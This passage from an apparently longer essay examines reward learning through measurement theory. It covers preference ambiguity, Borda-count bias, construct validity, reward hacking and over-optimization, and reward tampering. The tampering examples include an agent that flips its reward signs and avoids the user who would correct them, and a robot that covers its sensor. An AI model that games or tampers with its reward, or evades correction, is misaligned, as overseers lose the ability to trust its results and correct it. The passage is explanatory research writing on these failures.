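The first account assigns +1 to a clean floor and −1 to a dirty one. The second reverses both signs and also reverses the planner, so that it picks the worst action wherever the first planner picks the best. The two reversals cancel, so both accounts imply the same behavior. The owner might protest when the robot spreads dust in the kitchen, but that wouldn't rule out the second account, under which people protest when they get what they want.

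The general result is easy to prove because, for any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that ignores the reward function and produces the behaviour anyway. Watching the owner in more flats wouldn't remove this ambiguity, though it can reduce some of the ambiguity that remains when people choose perfectly. Without further assumptions, whatever the robot does, there is a goal that fits the owner's behaviour and makes the robot's loss at least half the largest loss any robot could have.

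When several hypotheses fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the hypothesis. The first two accounts are about equally simple, since adding two minus signs turns either into the other. The last two copy the behaviour into the goal or the routine, so they don't have to separate wants from mistakes. A realistic account has to separate them, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it would be long. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic account has to include the size of that effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

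Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a system needs "normative assumptions" about how goals and mistakes are related, which nobody can learn from behaviour alone. Inverse reward design makes one such assumption, that β, the designer's competence, is positive. Reversing the signs of both β and w* leaves its formula unchanged, so with β = −1 the robot that received the dirt reward would assign a 95 per cent probability to Alice preferring grass. Wentworth and Lorell need a similar assumption, because a valuation that treats pleasant rewards as signs of bad things would compress those rewards about equally well.

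Almost everyone would accept these assumptions, and nobody seriously thinks the owner wants a dirty kitchen. But the choice between the first account and the third is still open, because leaving the bedroom dusty could be an oversight or a preference. People who agree about everything the owner does may still disagree about which it is. Bridgman would have said that the question has no meaning if no procedure could settle it. A realist can say that the owner has a definite goal, but that it can't be found from behaviour alone.

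### A voting rule nobody chose

Most reward models learn from many people at once. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what happens when the data leave out something that affects people's answers, such as the rater's identity, instructions or mood. They call this missing information hidden context.

They prove that a standard reward model then ranks responses by their Borda count, the average chance that a rater prefers a response to another drawn at random. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons of random pairs and a model that can give each response any score. The Borda count is also a voting rule. With three candidates, each voter gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last.

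Suppose ten people judge three answers to a question about a dripping tap. Six own tools, three don't, and one is a tenant who isn't allowed to touch the plumbing. The numbers below, apart from the last column, show how much each answer is worth to each person. They come from a proof by Siththaranjan and colleagues, with the tap scenario added here.

| Answer | Six with tools | Three without tools | One tenant | Average value | Borda points |
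|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full repair instructions | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 12 |
| Short explanation of the cause | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 13 |
| Advice to call a plumber | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The instructions have by far the highest average value, and six people in ten rank them first. But the other four rank them last, and nobody ranks the explanation last, so the explanation wins the Borda count. If the advice to call a plumber has a score of 0, the fitted reward model gives the explanation about 1.17 and the instructions about 1.03, so training on these scores would favour the explanation. The model predicts that 46 per cent of people prefer the instructions to the explanation, although 60 per cent do.

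If the developers had left out the advice to call a plumber, the instructions would have won six to four. A realist who thinks one of these two answers is more helpful will find it odd that the winner depends on whether a third is included. Raters can also exploit the rule. If two of the six tool owners falsely rank the explanation last, the instructions win 12 points to 11.

In other cases the rule favours the majority too much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Their feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps them slightly and greatly harms the students who need the money.

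A better algorithm can't recover the average value from comparisons alone. Suppose one response is worth 0 to every user, and another is worth 3 to half of them and −1 to the rest. The second response is better, with an average value of 1. If it were worth 1 to half of them and −3 to the rest, its average would be −1 and it would be worse. Users would split evenly between the responses in both cases, so no number of comparisons can distinguish the two cases.

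Each of the ten people may have a definite preference about taps, but the developers' goal was a "helpful answer". If they hadn't already decided how to weigh the tenant against the tool owners, that goal didn't determine which answer was helpful, and the reward model set the weighting instead.

### Keep the goal, stipulate it or build it

A realist will still treat all of these results as problems of measurement. On this view, value learning is still inference, but it needs a better account of how people's answers go wrong. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating some questions, rewording others and leaving out answers from people who seem to have no opinion. This advice is good when people want something definite, such as a tap that stops dripping.

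It is less clear what to infer when the answer depends on the wording. One of Ghafouri and colleagues' raters scored a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 for harm, and a differently worded request for much the same thing at 0. A system that saw many answers like these, half in each wording, would become more and more confident that the harm is 50, a score nobody gave. Most of us would say 100 is closer to the truth, but we would be relying on our own view of reactors rather than on the rater's answers.

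A realist's system must also be able to conclude that there is nothing to infer yet. If someone with no opinion picks between two responses at random, a standard reward model learns that the responses are equally good. It would learn the same from someone who had thought about both and didn't mind which they got. But the person with no opinion may care a great deal once they see the consequences, so the system should be more careful with that person.

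Designers can instead stipulate a goal openly. In the tap example, the instructions win if the rule is to choose the answer with the highest average value, or the one that a majority prefers to each of the others. The Borda count selects the explanation. A rule that helps whoever benefits least selects the advice to call a plumber, which is worth 2 to everyone. So each answer wins under some reasonable rule, and more data about the ten people would not show which rule is correct.

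If designers stipulate the goal, value learning estimates a quantity they have defined. When their rule is to follow the majority's preference, a reward model can still be wrong about what the majority prefers, so its score is evidence about the goal even though the rule defines it. The choice of rule also affects which data designers can use. If they choose average value, they need to know how much people care, which comparisons don't show. They could ask for ratings, but Bansal and colleagues found that ratings and comparisons often disagree.

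Siththaranjan and colleagues tested a deliberate choice of this kind. They trained reward models on a dataset in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard model preferred the harmful response for 25 per cent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving one. They then trained a model that estimates a range of values for each response, and scored each response with a value near the bottom of its range. This reduced the figure to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. Neither this cautious rule nor the Borda count is a discovery about the raters, but the designers can state the cautious rule and other people can object to it.

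A third approach is to refine the goal and the measure together, as Chang's scientists improved their thermometers and their idea of temperature in turn. Slovic quotes a proposal that people who survey the public about the value of the environment should act "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". These surveyors would break a hard question into parts, point out conflicts and help people reach a view they can defend. A robot could show both answers to the student who chose one bet but put a higher price on the other, and ask which he wants to change. Wu makes similar suggestions for people who compare chatbot responses, such as having them state their criteria before they choose.

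Value learning would then partly consist of helping people decide what they want, and whoever asks the questions would influence the answer. Slovic describes the philosopher Douglas MacLean's argument that doctors are already in this position. If patients form their preferences while a doctor explains the options, the doctor can't just supply information and leave the decision to them. MacLean thinks doctors should accept that they help form the patient's preferences, and do so without dominating the patient.

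AI developers have an additional temptation, because it is convenient when people's answers fit the model that will learn from them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how interface design and other interventions can make people's answers fit a chosen model. This may help people express what they want more clearly, but it also makes a good fit weaker evidence that the model describes them accurately. A system rewarded according to the answers would also have an incentive to steer people towards ones that are easy to satisfy. Checking for consistency can't detect this steering, since people who have been steered may be as consistent as people who have thought carefully. A more demanding test is to show people how they would probably have answered if the question had been worded differently, and see whether they stand by their original answers.

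## Construct validity and mistakes in specifying a reward

Someone who gives the same answer when a question is reworded probably wants something definite, but a reward can still fail to measure what they want. Psychologists have the same difficulty with tests of anxiety or intelligence, because nobody can compare a person's score with their true level of either. They use the term construct validity for how well a score reflects the attribute the test's designers meant to measure, and they disagree about what construct validity consists of.

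### A network of expected relations

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) is about testing people without a criterion, meaning another measure that psychologists would accept as settling what a person's score should be. In one example, a test might measure how prone students are to anxiety. Its scores have a correlation of 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means neither quantity tends to rise with the other.) But ambitious students might sweat too, so perhaps the test measures academic ambition.

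More evidence can separate the two explanations. Suppose the scores also correlate 0.45 with how tense a student's fraternity brothers say he is, 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt his thinking, and 0.68 with an established anxiety scale. Suppose too that the scores are almost unrelated to social class and career plans, which counts against ambition as the explanation. Cronbach and Meehl called such a set of relations a "nomological network", a name Trochim traces to the Greek for "lawful" in *The Nomological Network*. A theory of anxiety predicts which correlations should be high and which close to zero, and the test is valid to the extent that these predictions are correct.

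A reward model for helpfulness needs a similar set of predictions. If it scores answers about dripping taps, then people who receive high-scoring answers should fix more taps, and plumbers should think well of those answers. The score should correlate only weakly with how often an answer compliments the user. If these predictions failed, that would count against the reward model.

A correlation can also be too high. Cronbach and Meehl expect older schoolchildren to do better on an intelligence test item, but they would distrust an item that correlated 0.95 with age. Similarly, helpful answers are often longer than unhelpful ones, but a helpfulness score that correlated 0.95 with length would mostly measure length.

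When a prediction fails, the network does not show what went wrong. If plumbers disagree with the reward model, the model may be wrong, the plumbers may be judging how professional an answer sounds, or the developers may have a muddled idea of helpfulness. Human judgement is not automatically the better measure. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a psychiatrist who rates an easy-going patient as rigid, partly because the patient straightened a desk blotter. A test that counts dots in a drawing could be just as good a guide to rigidity.

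Intelligence tests, like thermoscopes, first earned trust by agreeing with people's judgements, in this case those of teachers. By 1955, Cronbach and Meehl would believe an IQ score of 135 over three teachers who complained that the child was stupid. Developers should trust a reward model over its raters only if the related theory and evidence support the model.

### Too little and too much

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, later grouped the threats to validity into two kinds. A test may leave out part of the attribute, or its scores may vary for reasons unrelated to it. A driving test in an empty car park has the first problem because it leaves out traffic, and one with instructions in difficult English has the second because it partly measures reading.

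Both threats apply to reward models. If raters only compare single replies, the score may leave out how helpful a chatbot is over a long conversation. If raters like confident answers, the score also measures confidence. Developers can test for the first problem by checking whether answers that differ in helpfulness get different scores, and for the second by checking whether equally helpful answers get the same score.

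Developers have to decide what helpfulness includes before they can sort problems under Messick's headings. Extra points for a warm tone are an error if helpfulness is only about taps, but not if it includes how the user feels afterwards.

### Whether helpfulness moves the score

Children with bigger feet tend to read better, because feet grow and reading improves with age. Shoe size also correlates with vocabulary and arithmetic, as a reading test should, but nobody thinks it measures reading. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. Shoe size fails this definition because learning to read does not make feet grow. Researchers should therefore study how the attribute affects the score, not how the attribute relates to other attributes.

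On this definition, a test can be valid before anyone has evidence for its validity, or invalid despite a great deal of such evidence. Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh, in *Validity and Truth*, compare this to the difference between a statement being true and someone verifying it. They also point out that if measuring were merely correlating, everything would measure everything else to some extent.

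Developers can test what affects a helpfulness score by editing answers. They could replace the correct washer size with a wrong one, keep the length and tone the same, and see whether the score falls. Then they could make the tone more confident without changing the washer size. If the score is a good measure of helpfulness, only the first edit should lower it, and the second should have no effect.

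The second edit matters because the two-part definition is easy to satisfy. A score that depended almost entirely on length and only slightly on helpfulness would still meet it, because differences in helpfulness would cause differences in the score. *Validity and Truth* describes a stricter standard from the theory of latent variables, which are attributes that researchers infer from their effects on observations. In the simplest such models, the expected score rises with the attribute and, once the attribute is fixed, depends on nothing else. If the longer of two equally helpful answers tends to score higher, the score is biased.

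A good statistical fit is not enough to show that a measured attribute exists. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and a researcher treated the results as answers to a test. The data fitted a standard model of ability perfectly, though the results presumably did not depend on any ability. A reward model may likewise fit people's choices well even if no single quality of the answers produced those choices.

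### Scores that an attribute causes and scores that people compose

A questionnaire about dominance might ask people whether they would make a good military leader and whether they try to control others. Borsboom and colleagues describe dominance as causing people to agree with such statements. Socioeconomic status works the other way round. Researchers compose it from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases someone's status rather than resulting from it. A score composed this way is called an index, and it doesn't require anything to exist beyond its parts.

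The distinction matters when researchers drop an item. Removing one question from a dominance questionnaire makes it a little less precise, but it still measures dominance, whereas removing income from an index of status changes what the index represents.

A reward that adds up verdicts on accuracy, completeness and politeness looks like an index, whose parts need not rise and fall together, since an accurate answer can be rude. Training a reward model on people's choices relies instead on the assumption that each answer has a single hidden amount of helpfulness that drives every choice. If that is right, different signs of helpfulness should rise and fall together. Helpfulness may fit both descriptions. For example, adding a missing step to an answer about fixing a tap makes it more helpful, and the more helpful answer then leads to more fixed taps and better ratings. In that case developers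 can ask whether helpfulness causes the ratings, but they first have to decide what it is composed of.

An older theory of testing seems to avoid this problem. It divides each score into a "true score" and an error, and defines the true score as the average someone would get by taking the same test repeatedly under the same conditions. *Latent variables* (Borsboom, 2009) calls this an operationalist concept because the test determines what the true score is. Every test is then automatically valid for its own true score, which *Validity and Truth* calls "the price of operationalism".

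Developers can't detect a rater's consistent errors if they judge a reward model only by how well it predicts the rater's long-run average score. If the rater always overlooks a wrong washer size, that average, known as the true score, won't reflect the mistake.

### What reward models respond to

Recent studies supply parts of a network for reward models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten publicly available reward models to score every possible single-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each model scored about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, which are the words and fragments of text in its vocabulary.

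Two models from the same developer gave quite different results. One gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder", and the other to "freedom". The second model gave some of its lowest scores to scraps of computer code and to the word "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that names of minority groups appear mostly in the rejected examples of safety training, so the models learn to give them low scores even where they are harmless. In Messick's terms, the scores vary for a reason unrelated to the question.

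Word frequency also affected the scores. When the question was about the best thing ever, more common words scored higher in all ten models. Common words tend to be more positive, and after Christian and colleagues controlled for this, the effect remained in only two models for that question, but in eight when the question was about the worst thing ever.

One study compared reward models' rankings with human opinion, using a website where 12,515 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of things, such as bike lanes and sliced bread. It measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau averaged 0.29 between a reward model and the human ranking, and 0.55 between two reward models. If there are no ties, a model and the humans put about 64 per cent of pairs in the same order, and two models about 78 per cent.

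The models therefore agree with one another more than they agree with people. Shared biases from similar training would produce this pattern, so the models' agreement is weak evidence of validity. The human ranking is also an imperfect criterion, because the website's users saw pictures, answered a slightly different question and were not a representative sample. These models were not built to rank sliced bread, so a poor result here does not rule out a better one on ordinary requests.

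Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) came closer to a causal test in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*. They studied four reward models that estimate whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. A language model wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and they kept the one that the reward model scored highest. This raised the average accuracy on four sets of problems from 64.4 per cent without a reward model to 66.5 per cent. When they showed the reward model the solutions without the problem, accuracy was still 66.1 per cent.

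A reward model that chooses solutions almost as well without the question does not seem to be checking whether they answer it. Xu and colleagues conclude that such models mostly judge whether a solution is coherent. But solutions usually repeat much of the problem, so deleting it may remove little information. The reward model also added only 2.1 points when the problem was included, so there was little gain to lose. When a weaker model wrote the solutions, choosing the best of eight raised accuracy from 24.8 to 35.2 per cent, and deleting the problem reduced this to 32.2 per cent.

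Other edits changed the scores much more. When Xu and colleagues paired the weaker model's solutions with the wrong problems, accuracy fell to 24.0 per cent, slightly worse than with no reward model. Replacing the numbers in a problem also changed the scores considerably, as it should if the scores are valid, because the old solution is then probably wrong. The reward models evidently do compare the solution with the problem when they can. The study shows that coherence has a large effect on their scores, even though coherent solutions can be wrong.

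Before reward models became common, researchers built evaluation metrics, programs that score machine translations or summaries, to find out how good a system was. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that researchers working on metrics and on reward models do much the same work but rarely read each other's work. Gehrmann tested a small translation metric from 2022 on a reward model benchmark, where the task is to pick the translation that people had rated higher. On difficult pairs translated from English into Chinese, the metric was right 86 per cent of the time, against 80 and 79 per cent for two much larger language models acting as judges. From English into German it scored 68 per cent, against 61 and 69. It did worse on translations into English, scoring 59 per cent on those from Chinese, against 77 and 76.

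The usefulness of a score therefore depends on the kind of answer being scored, and a general judge's success in one language is poor evidence about another. In a second experiment, Gehrmann asked language models whether summaries were faithful to the original articles. Two of the strongest models then available agreed with each other 89 per cent of the time, while human raters agree only 73 per cent of the time. Yet a smaller model trained for the task matched the human verdicts better than those two models did. The two were probably relying on the same features of the text, which were not always the ones people had in mind.

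### What a small difference in score is worth

Reward models return precise numbers, and training adjusts the system in response to every difference between them. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, asked whether small differences mean anything. One of their prompts is "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". Novak Djokovic won the men's singles and Robert Farah won the men's doubles, so both names are correct. A widely used reward model gave Djokovic −1.3 and Farah −19.3. It scored Jack Sock, who didn't win anything there that year, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

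Viswanathan and colleagues tested four reward models on a benchmark in which each prompt has several good answers and several bad ones. The models scored a good answer above a bad one between 93 and 99 per cent of the time. When two answers were equally good or equally bad, the models scored them as equal only 35 to 45 per cent of the time, even though the test ignored gaps smaller than a tenth of the typical spread of scores. This test is close to the stricter standard for latent variables, since it holds quality fixed and checks whether the score still varies. It assumes that all the good answers to a prompt are equally good.

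A short calculation shows how a score can do so well on one test and so badly on the other. Suppose answers come in distinct levels of quality, one point apart, and the reward model adds an error of anything up to half a point in either direction. These errors never put a worse answer above a better one, but two answers of the same quality almost never receive exactly the same score. Even if developers ignore gaps of up to a tenth of a point, 81 per cent (0.9²) of equal pairs still appear to differ in quality. Benchmarks that always pair a better answer with a worse one cannot detect these false differences.

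### Raters who reward the means

The raters may also judge accurately and still produce the wrong reward. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, the assistant should look for healthier ice cream instead of cooking more vegetables.

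People often choose according to value in the reinforcement learning sense, which includes what a situation leads to, but the usual training procedure treats their choices as reports of immediate reward. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps by value, and the comparisons connect all the states, then with unlimited data the procedure learns the value function, up to a constant. It then uses that function as the reward.

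To show how much harm this can do, they use an example with three states that could describe an AI agent handling a researcher's grant applications. On an ordinary day the reward is 0, and there is a 1 in 15 chance that a call for proposals arrives the next day. A day of work on the application gives the researcher a reward of −1. If the agent submits it, a grant arrives the next day with a reward of 20, and then the waiting starts again. A full round takes 17 days on average and earns a total reward of 19, or about 1.12 a day.

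| | True reward | Value, compared with an ordinary day |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 0 | 0 |
| Day working on the application | −1 | 16.8 |
| Day of the grant | 20 | 18.9 |
| Daily average if the agent submits | 1.12 | 2.1 |
| Daily average if it polishes the application forever | −1 | 16.8 |

A rater who sees the agent working on an application is right to approve, because the work leads to a grant. But if the reward model learns the numbers in the last column, the best policy under that reward is to polish the same application forever. The researcher then loses 1 a day, the worst result of any policy. Polishing is still the best policy under the learned reward even when that reward is a mixture of 87 per cent true reward and 13 per cent value.

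The same values would do no harm as potentials for reward shaping, because another day of polishing leaves the potential unchanged.

The raters' choices in this example measure value well and reward badly. Messick would say that validity belongs to an interpretation of the scores, not to the test. Borsboom and colleagues prefer to call a test valid for one attribute and invalid for another, which means nearly the same thing here. On either view, developers who collect comparisons have to say what they think the comparisons measure.

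### What counts as a specification mistake

Suppose developers find that their reward model adds points for reassuring phrases such as "don't worry, this is easy". Whether they have made a mistake depends on whether they think a reward measures the intended goal or defines it.

On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the extra points for reassuring phrases are a mistake if they make scores depart from the expected pattern, for instance because reassured users fix no more taps. On the causal account, they are a mistake if the phrases raise the score without making the answer more helpful, even if nobody notices. If helpfulness is an index, the developers have to check whether reassurance was among the parts they agreed on. Its weight is harder to criticize, because there is no true weight to discover. The developers can still defend a weight by showing that the index predicts something they care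 about, as researchers might weight income and education to predict health.

On the definition view, it is not a mistake, because reassuring phrases are part of the goal until somebody removes them.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give a mathematical account of when a mistake could do damage. They compare a true reward function with a proxy, the reward function used in training. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected total rewards of a policy π under the two functions. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

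J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward and a true reward form a hackable pair if switching from one policy to another can increase the proxy reward while decreasing the true reward. If no switch does this, the pair is unhackable.

One example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner cares about all three equally, so the true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable even though it leaves out the kitchen, because it never ranks one set of rooms above a larger set.

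Whether a proxy is safe depends on how much the rooms differ in value. If the true rewards are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives 1 for every room is still safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the proxy is unsafe because it rewards the attic and bedroom together (worth 2.5) more than the kitchen alone. Leaving things out of a proxy is harmless when their combined value is less than that of any single thing it includes.

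This reassuring result no longer holds once the robot can act at random. For example, a robot that always cleans the attic and nothing else earns 1 under both the true reward and the proxy that ignores the kitchen. A second robot that always cleans the kitchen, and cleans the attic nine times in ten, earns 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. Training that turned the second robot into the first would raise the proxy reward by 0.1 and lower the true reward by 0.9.

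The main theorem generalizes this. Across all policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based on the current state, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same total. The same is true across only nearly optimal policies, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for any finite list of policies that includes at least two that behave differently, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies identically to it nor gives them all the same total.

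The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because a single pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that training may never encounter such a pair, and that the loss may be tiny if it does. They still conclude that developers should limit how far they optimize learned rewards and check the resulting policy before using it.

The theorem also assumes which reward is the true one. The definition of hackability is symmetric, so swapping the proxy and the true reward doesn't change whether the pair is hackable. The mathematics can show that the two rewards conflict, but determining which is the true reward requires something outside the mathematics.

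### How training can spoil a good score

A score can pass every validity test on ordinary answers and still fail on the answers that training produces. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which Gehrmann states as the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Suppose a complete answer about a tap has five steps. The reward model gives 3 points for each correct step and 1 for each reassuring phrase. Each correct step is worth 3 points to the user, but each reassuring phrase wastes time and lowers the answer's value by 1. Before training, answers contain zero to five correct steps and zero to two reassuring phrases, with every combination equally common.

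| | Correct steps | Reassuring phrases | Score | Real helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer before training | 2.5 | 1 | 8.5 | 6.5 |
| Partway through training | 5 | 1 | 16 | 14 |
| After more training | 5 | 20 | 35 | −5 |

Before training, the score correlates 0.95 with real helpfulness, because phrases account for only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in scores. At first, training adds missing steps, and both the score and real helpfulness rise. Once every answer has all five steps, only phrases can raise the score further. They then account for all of the remaining variation, and the correlation is −1 even though the reward model has not changed.

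So the 0.95 describes the reward model on a particular collection of answers, and training replaces that collection. Training also removes the differences between answers that the score measures well and leaves the ones it measures badly. A causal test before training could have revealed the problem, because adding phrases to an answer that already had all its steps would have raised the score.

Viswanathan and colleagues produced this effect on purpose. They built a set of paired answers, and in 80 per cent of the pairs the favoured answer was the one that followed the user's instructions better. In the other 20 per cent, both answers followed the instructions equally well, and the favoured one hedged with words such as "possibly" and "maybe". They trained a reward model on these pairs and then trained a language model on its scores. The language model got better at following instructions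 and then worse, while hedging more and more. When given a riddle, it soon answered that the solution was a casino, or possibly a nightclub or a bar, but most likely a casino. When only 10 per cent of the pairs favoured hedging, performance still declined, but less sharply.

Because the researchers planted the flaw, the experiment shows how over-optimization works but not how common it is. Skalse and colleagues describe an earlier study in which researchers wrote flawed rewards for nine tasks. Optimizing those rewards led to reward hacking in five of the tasks.

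Viswanathan and colleagues propose not rewarding small differences in score. They run the reward model four times on each answer, randomly switching off 2 per cent of its internal units, to estimate how uncertain each score is. They then group answers whose scores are probably close together and give every answer in a group the same reward. In the experiment with hedging, the language model hedged less and kept following instructions. In 24 comparisons with ordinary training, using four existing reward models, the method did clearly better in ten and about as well in the rest.

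The method can also erase small differences that are real. On the benchmark with several good answers, grouping raised one reward model's success at recognizing equal answers from 41 to 79 per cent, but its success at telling good answers from bad fell from 97 to 83 per cent.

### What an operationalist can say instead

Realists argue that a score can be wrong only if there is something for it to be wrong about. Messick wrote that "one must be an ontological realist in order to be an epistemological fallibilist", and Borsboom and colleagues quote him approvingly. If they are right, an operationalist can't describe over-optimization as a loss of validity.

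In the hedging experiment, a program checked whether the language model had followed the instructions. The score and the program's verdicts rose together for a while and then diverged. An operationalist can describe this as a growing disagreement between two procedures. The other studies also compared scores with the results of another procedure, such as votes or ratings, and never with helpfulness itself, so an operationalist can accept all their results.

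The psychologists Spiker and McCandless wanted, on these grounds, to replace construct validity with a record of how well each test predicts other observations. Cronbach and Meehl object that such a record covers only situations already studied. A counsellor often has to predict how a client will behave in a new situation, and can do so only by relying on a general idea such as anxiety.

Developers need the same kind of prediction, since training keeps producing answers unlike any that raters have seen. On Bridgman's view, a score has no meaning outside the range of answers that people compared, so an operationalist might advise developers to stop training or collect new comparisons when answers leave that range. A realist would give the same good advice. But deciding which new answers are similar enough to the old ones requires some idea of which similarities matter. For example, the answers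 with 20 reassuring phrases contain the same five steps as the best of the old ones.

Hempel's objection that concepts would multiply also applies to rewards that use a separate list of criteria for each question. If the criteria for advice on a dripping tap and those for a wedding speech measure different things, it is odd to say that a model has become more helpful overall. Borsboom and colleagues raise the same problem about adaptive tests, in which different people answer different questions that are meant to measure one ability.

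The operationalist's best option is to define helpfulness by a procedure other than the reward model. The developers could define an answer's helpfulness as 3 times the number of correct steps minus the number of reassuring phrases, as judged by a panel of plumbers. The reward model would then be a way to predict the panel's verdict without convening it, and the answers with 20 reassuring phrases would show that it predicts badly. This definition accounts for everything developers normally mean by over-optimization, except the possibility that the panel itself is wrong.

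If the reward model's own score defines helpfulness, this option is not available. By that definition, the answers with 20 reassuring phrases are the most helpful the system has written, and a developer who stopped training when the fifth step appeared stopped too soon.

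## Reward tampering under each view

An answer padded with 20 reassuring phrases exploits a reward model without altering it. A more capable system could also get a high reward by changing the process that produces the reward, which includes the reward function's code, its inputs and the people who give feedback. Researchers call this reward tampering, or wireheading. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) mentions a 1954 experiment in which rats could press a button to stimulate the pleasure centre of their brains. The rats pressed it so persistently that they forgot to eat and sleep.

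*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) distinguishes tampering from other reward hacking. A badly specified reward function still measures what its designers built it to measure, and they can fix the problem by writing a better one. Tampering interferes with the measurement itself, so a better reward function doesn't help if the system can still interfere with the measurement.

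### When covering the sensor pays

Suppose the cleaning robot's sensor now reports cleanliness instead of dust, on a scale from 0 to 10. The robot can clean the room or cover the sensor.

| | Sensor reading | Real cleanliness |
|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | 8 | 8 |
| Cover the sensor | 10 | 0 |

As in the earlier tape example, a robot that pursues the sensor reading succeeds by covering the sensor, while a robot that pursues cleanliness would only corrupt its evidence about cleanliness.

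Now suppose the robot is unsure which of the two counts, and believes with probability p that it is the reading. Cleaning is worth 8 either way, and covering is worth 10p on average. The robot should therefore cover the sensor only if p is greater than 0.8. At p = 0.5, covering is worth 5, so the robot cleans.

The threshold is this high only because a covered sensor reads only slightly higher than an uncovered one. In the software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017), an agent moves around a grid where one tile lets it replace every reward with about 10¹⁶. If covering the robot's sensor raised its reward that much, a probability of one in a quadrillion would be enough to make covering it worthwhile.

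Capping the reward helps an unsure robot that calculates like this, but real learning algorithms often don't find the best policy. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) trained agents with a satiation signal, which rewards an agent for relieving a need and has a provable limit on its total. In both tasks, the agents relieved their needs and left the task unsolved, although solving it was optimal at every setting tested. Adding a modest penalty for resetting the signal got them to do the task again.

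An agent that pursues reward may not know at first that it can tamper. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) discusses a "delusion box", a device proposed by Ring and Orseau that lets an agent alter its own observations. The agent always gets a reward of 1 inside the box and less on average outside. As the agent explores, it can become almost certain that the box exists, and it should then use the box.

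### Changing the rule or deceiving it

Everitt and colleagues divide tampering into two kinds. An agent tampers with the reward function if it changes the function's code or interferes with the feedback used to train it. Some versions of Super Mario, for example, have a bug that lets a player run any code by making the right sequence of moves, so a capable agent might set its own score. An agent tampers with the function's inputs if it feeds the function false information without changing the code. A self-driving car would do this if it used a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived, then stopped driving. Covering the robot's sensor is also input tampering.

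Everitt and colleagues study tampering with the reward function in a grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want only diamonds there, but the reward function initially gives +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both values. Two other squares let the agent change the signs itself. An ordinary reinforcement learning agent changes the diamond reward to +1, avoids the user, and collects both rocks and diamonds. With one of each in the goal area, it earns 2 per step, while the intended reward function would give 0.

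In the grid for input tampering, the agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds the agent sees in the goal area. One square adds a fake diamond that stays in the agent's view wherever it goes, like a picture stuck to a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by collecting four fakes and then visiting the goal area.

Everitt and colleagues point out that nobody can identify tampering from the states, actions and rewards alone. Someone also has to specify which part of the world is the reward function and under what conditions that function should match the intended one. In the first grid, the conditions are that the agent doesn't avoid the user and doesn't step on the squares that flip the numbers.

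Input tampering is awkward for anyone who thinks the reward function defines the intended goal. They can object to a robot that rewrites its code, just as a referee can object to a player who changes the scoreboard. But when the robot covers its sensor, the function receives a 10 and returns a 10, exactly as written. They could add a rule that the lens must be clear, but the obvious reason to add it is that a covered lens gives no information about the floor.

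### Judging plans by the current reward function

An agent has no reason to rewrite its reward function if it judges every plan by the function it has now. R(S; Θ) is the reward that a function with settings Θ gives to a state S. An ordinary agent planning at time k adds up R(Sₜ; Θₜ) over future times t, using whatever settings will be in place at each time. The safer agent adds up R(Sₜ; Θₖ), using its settings at time k for every future state.

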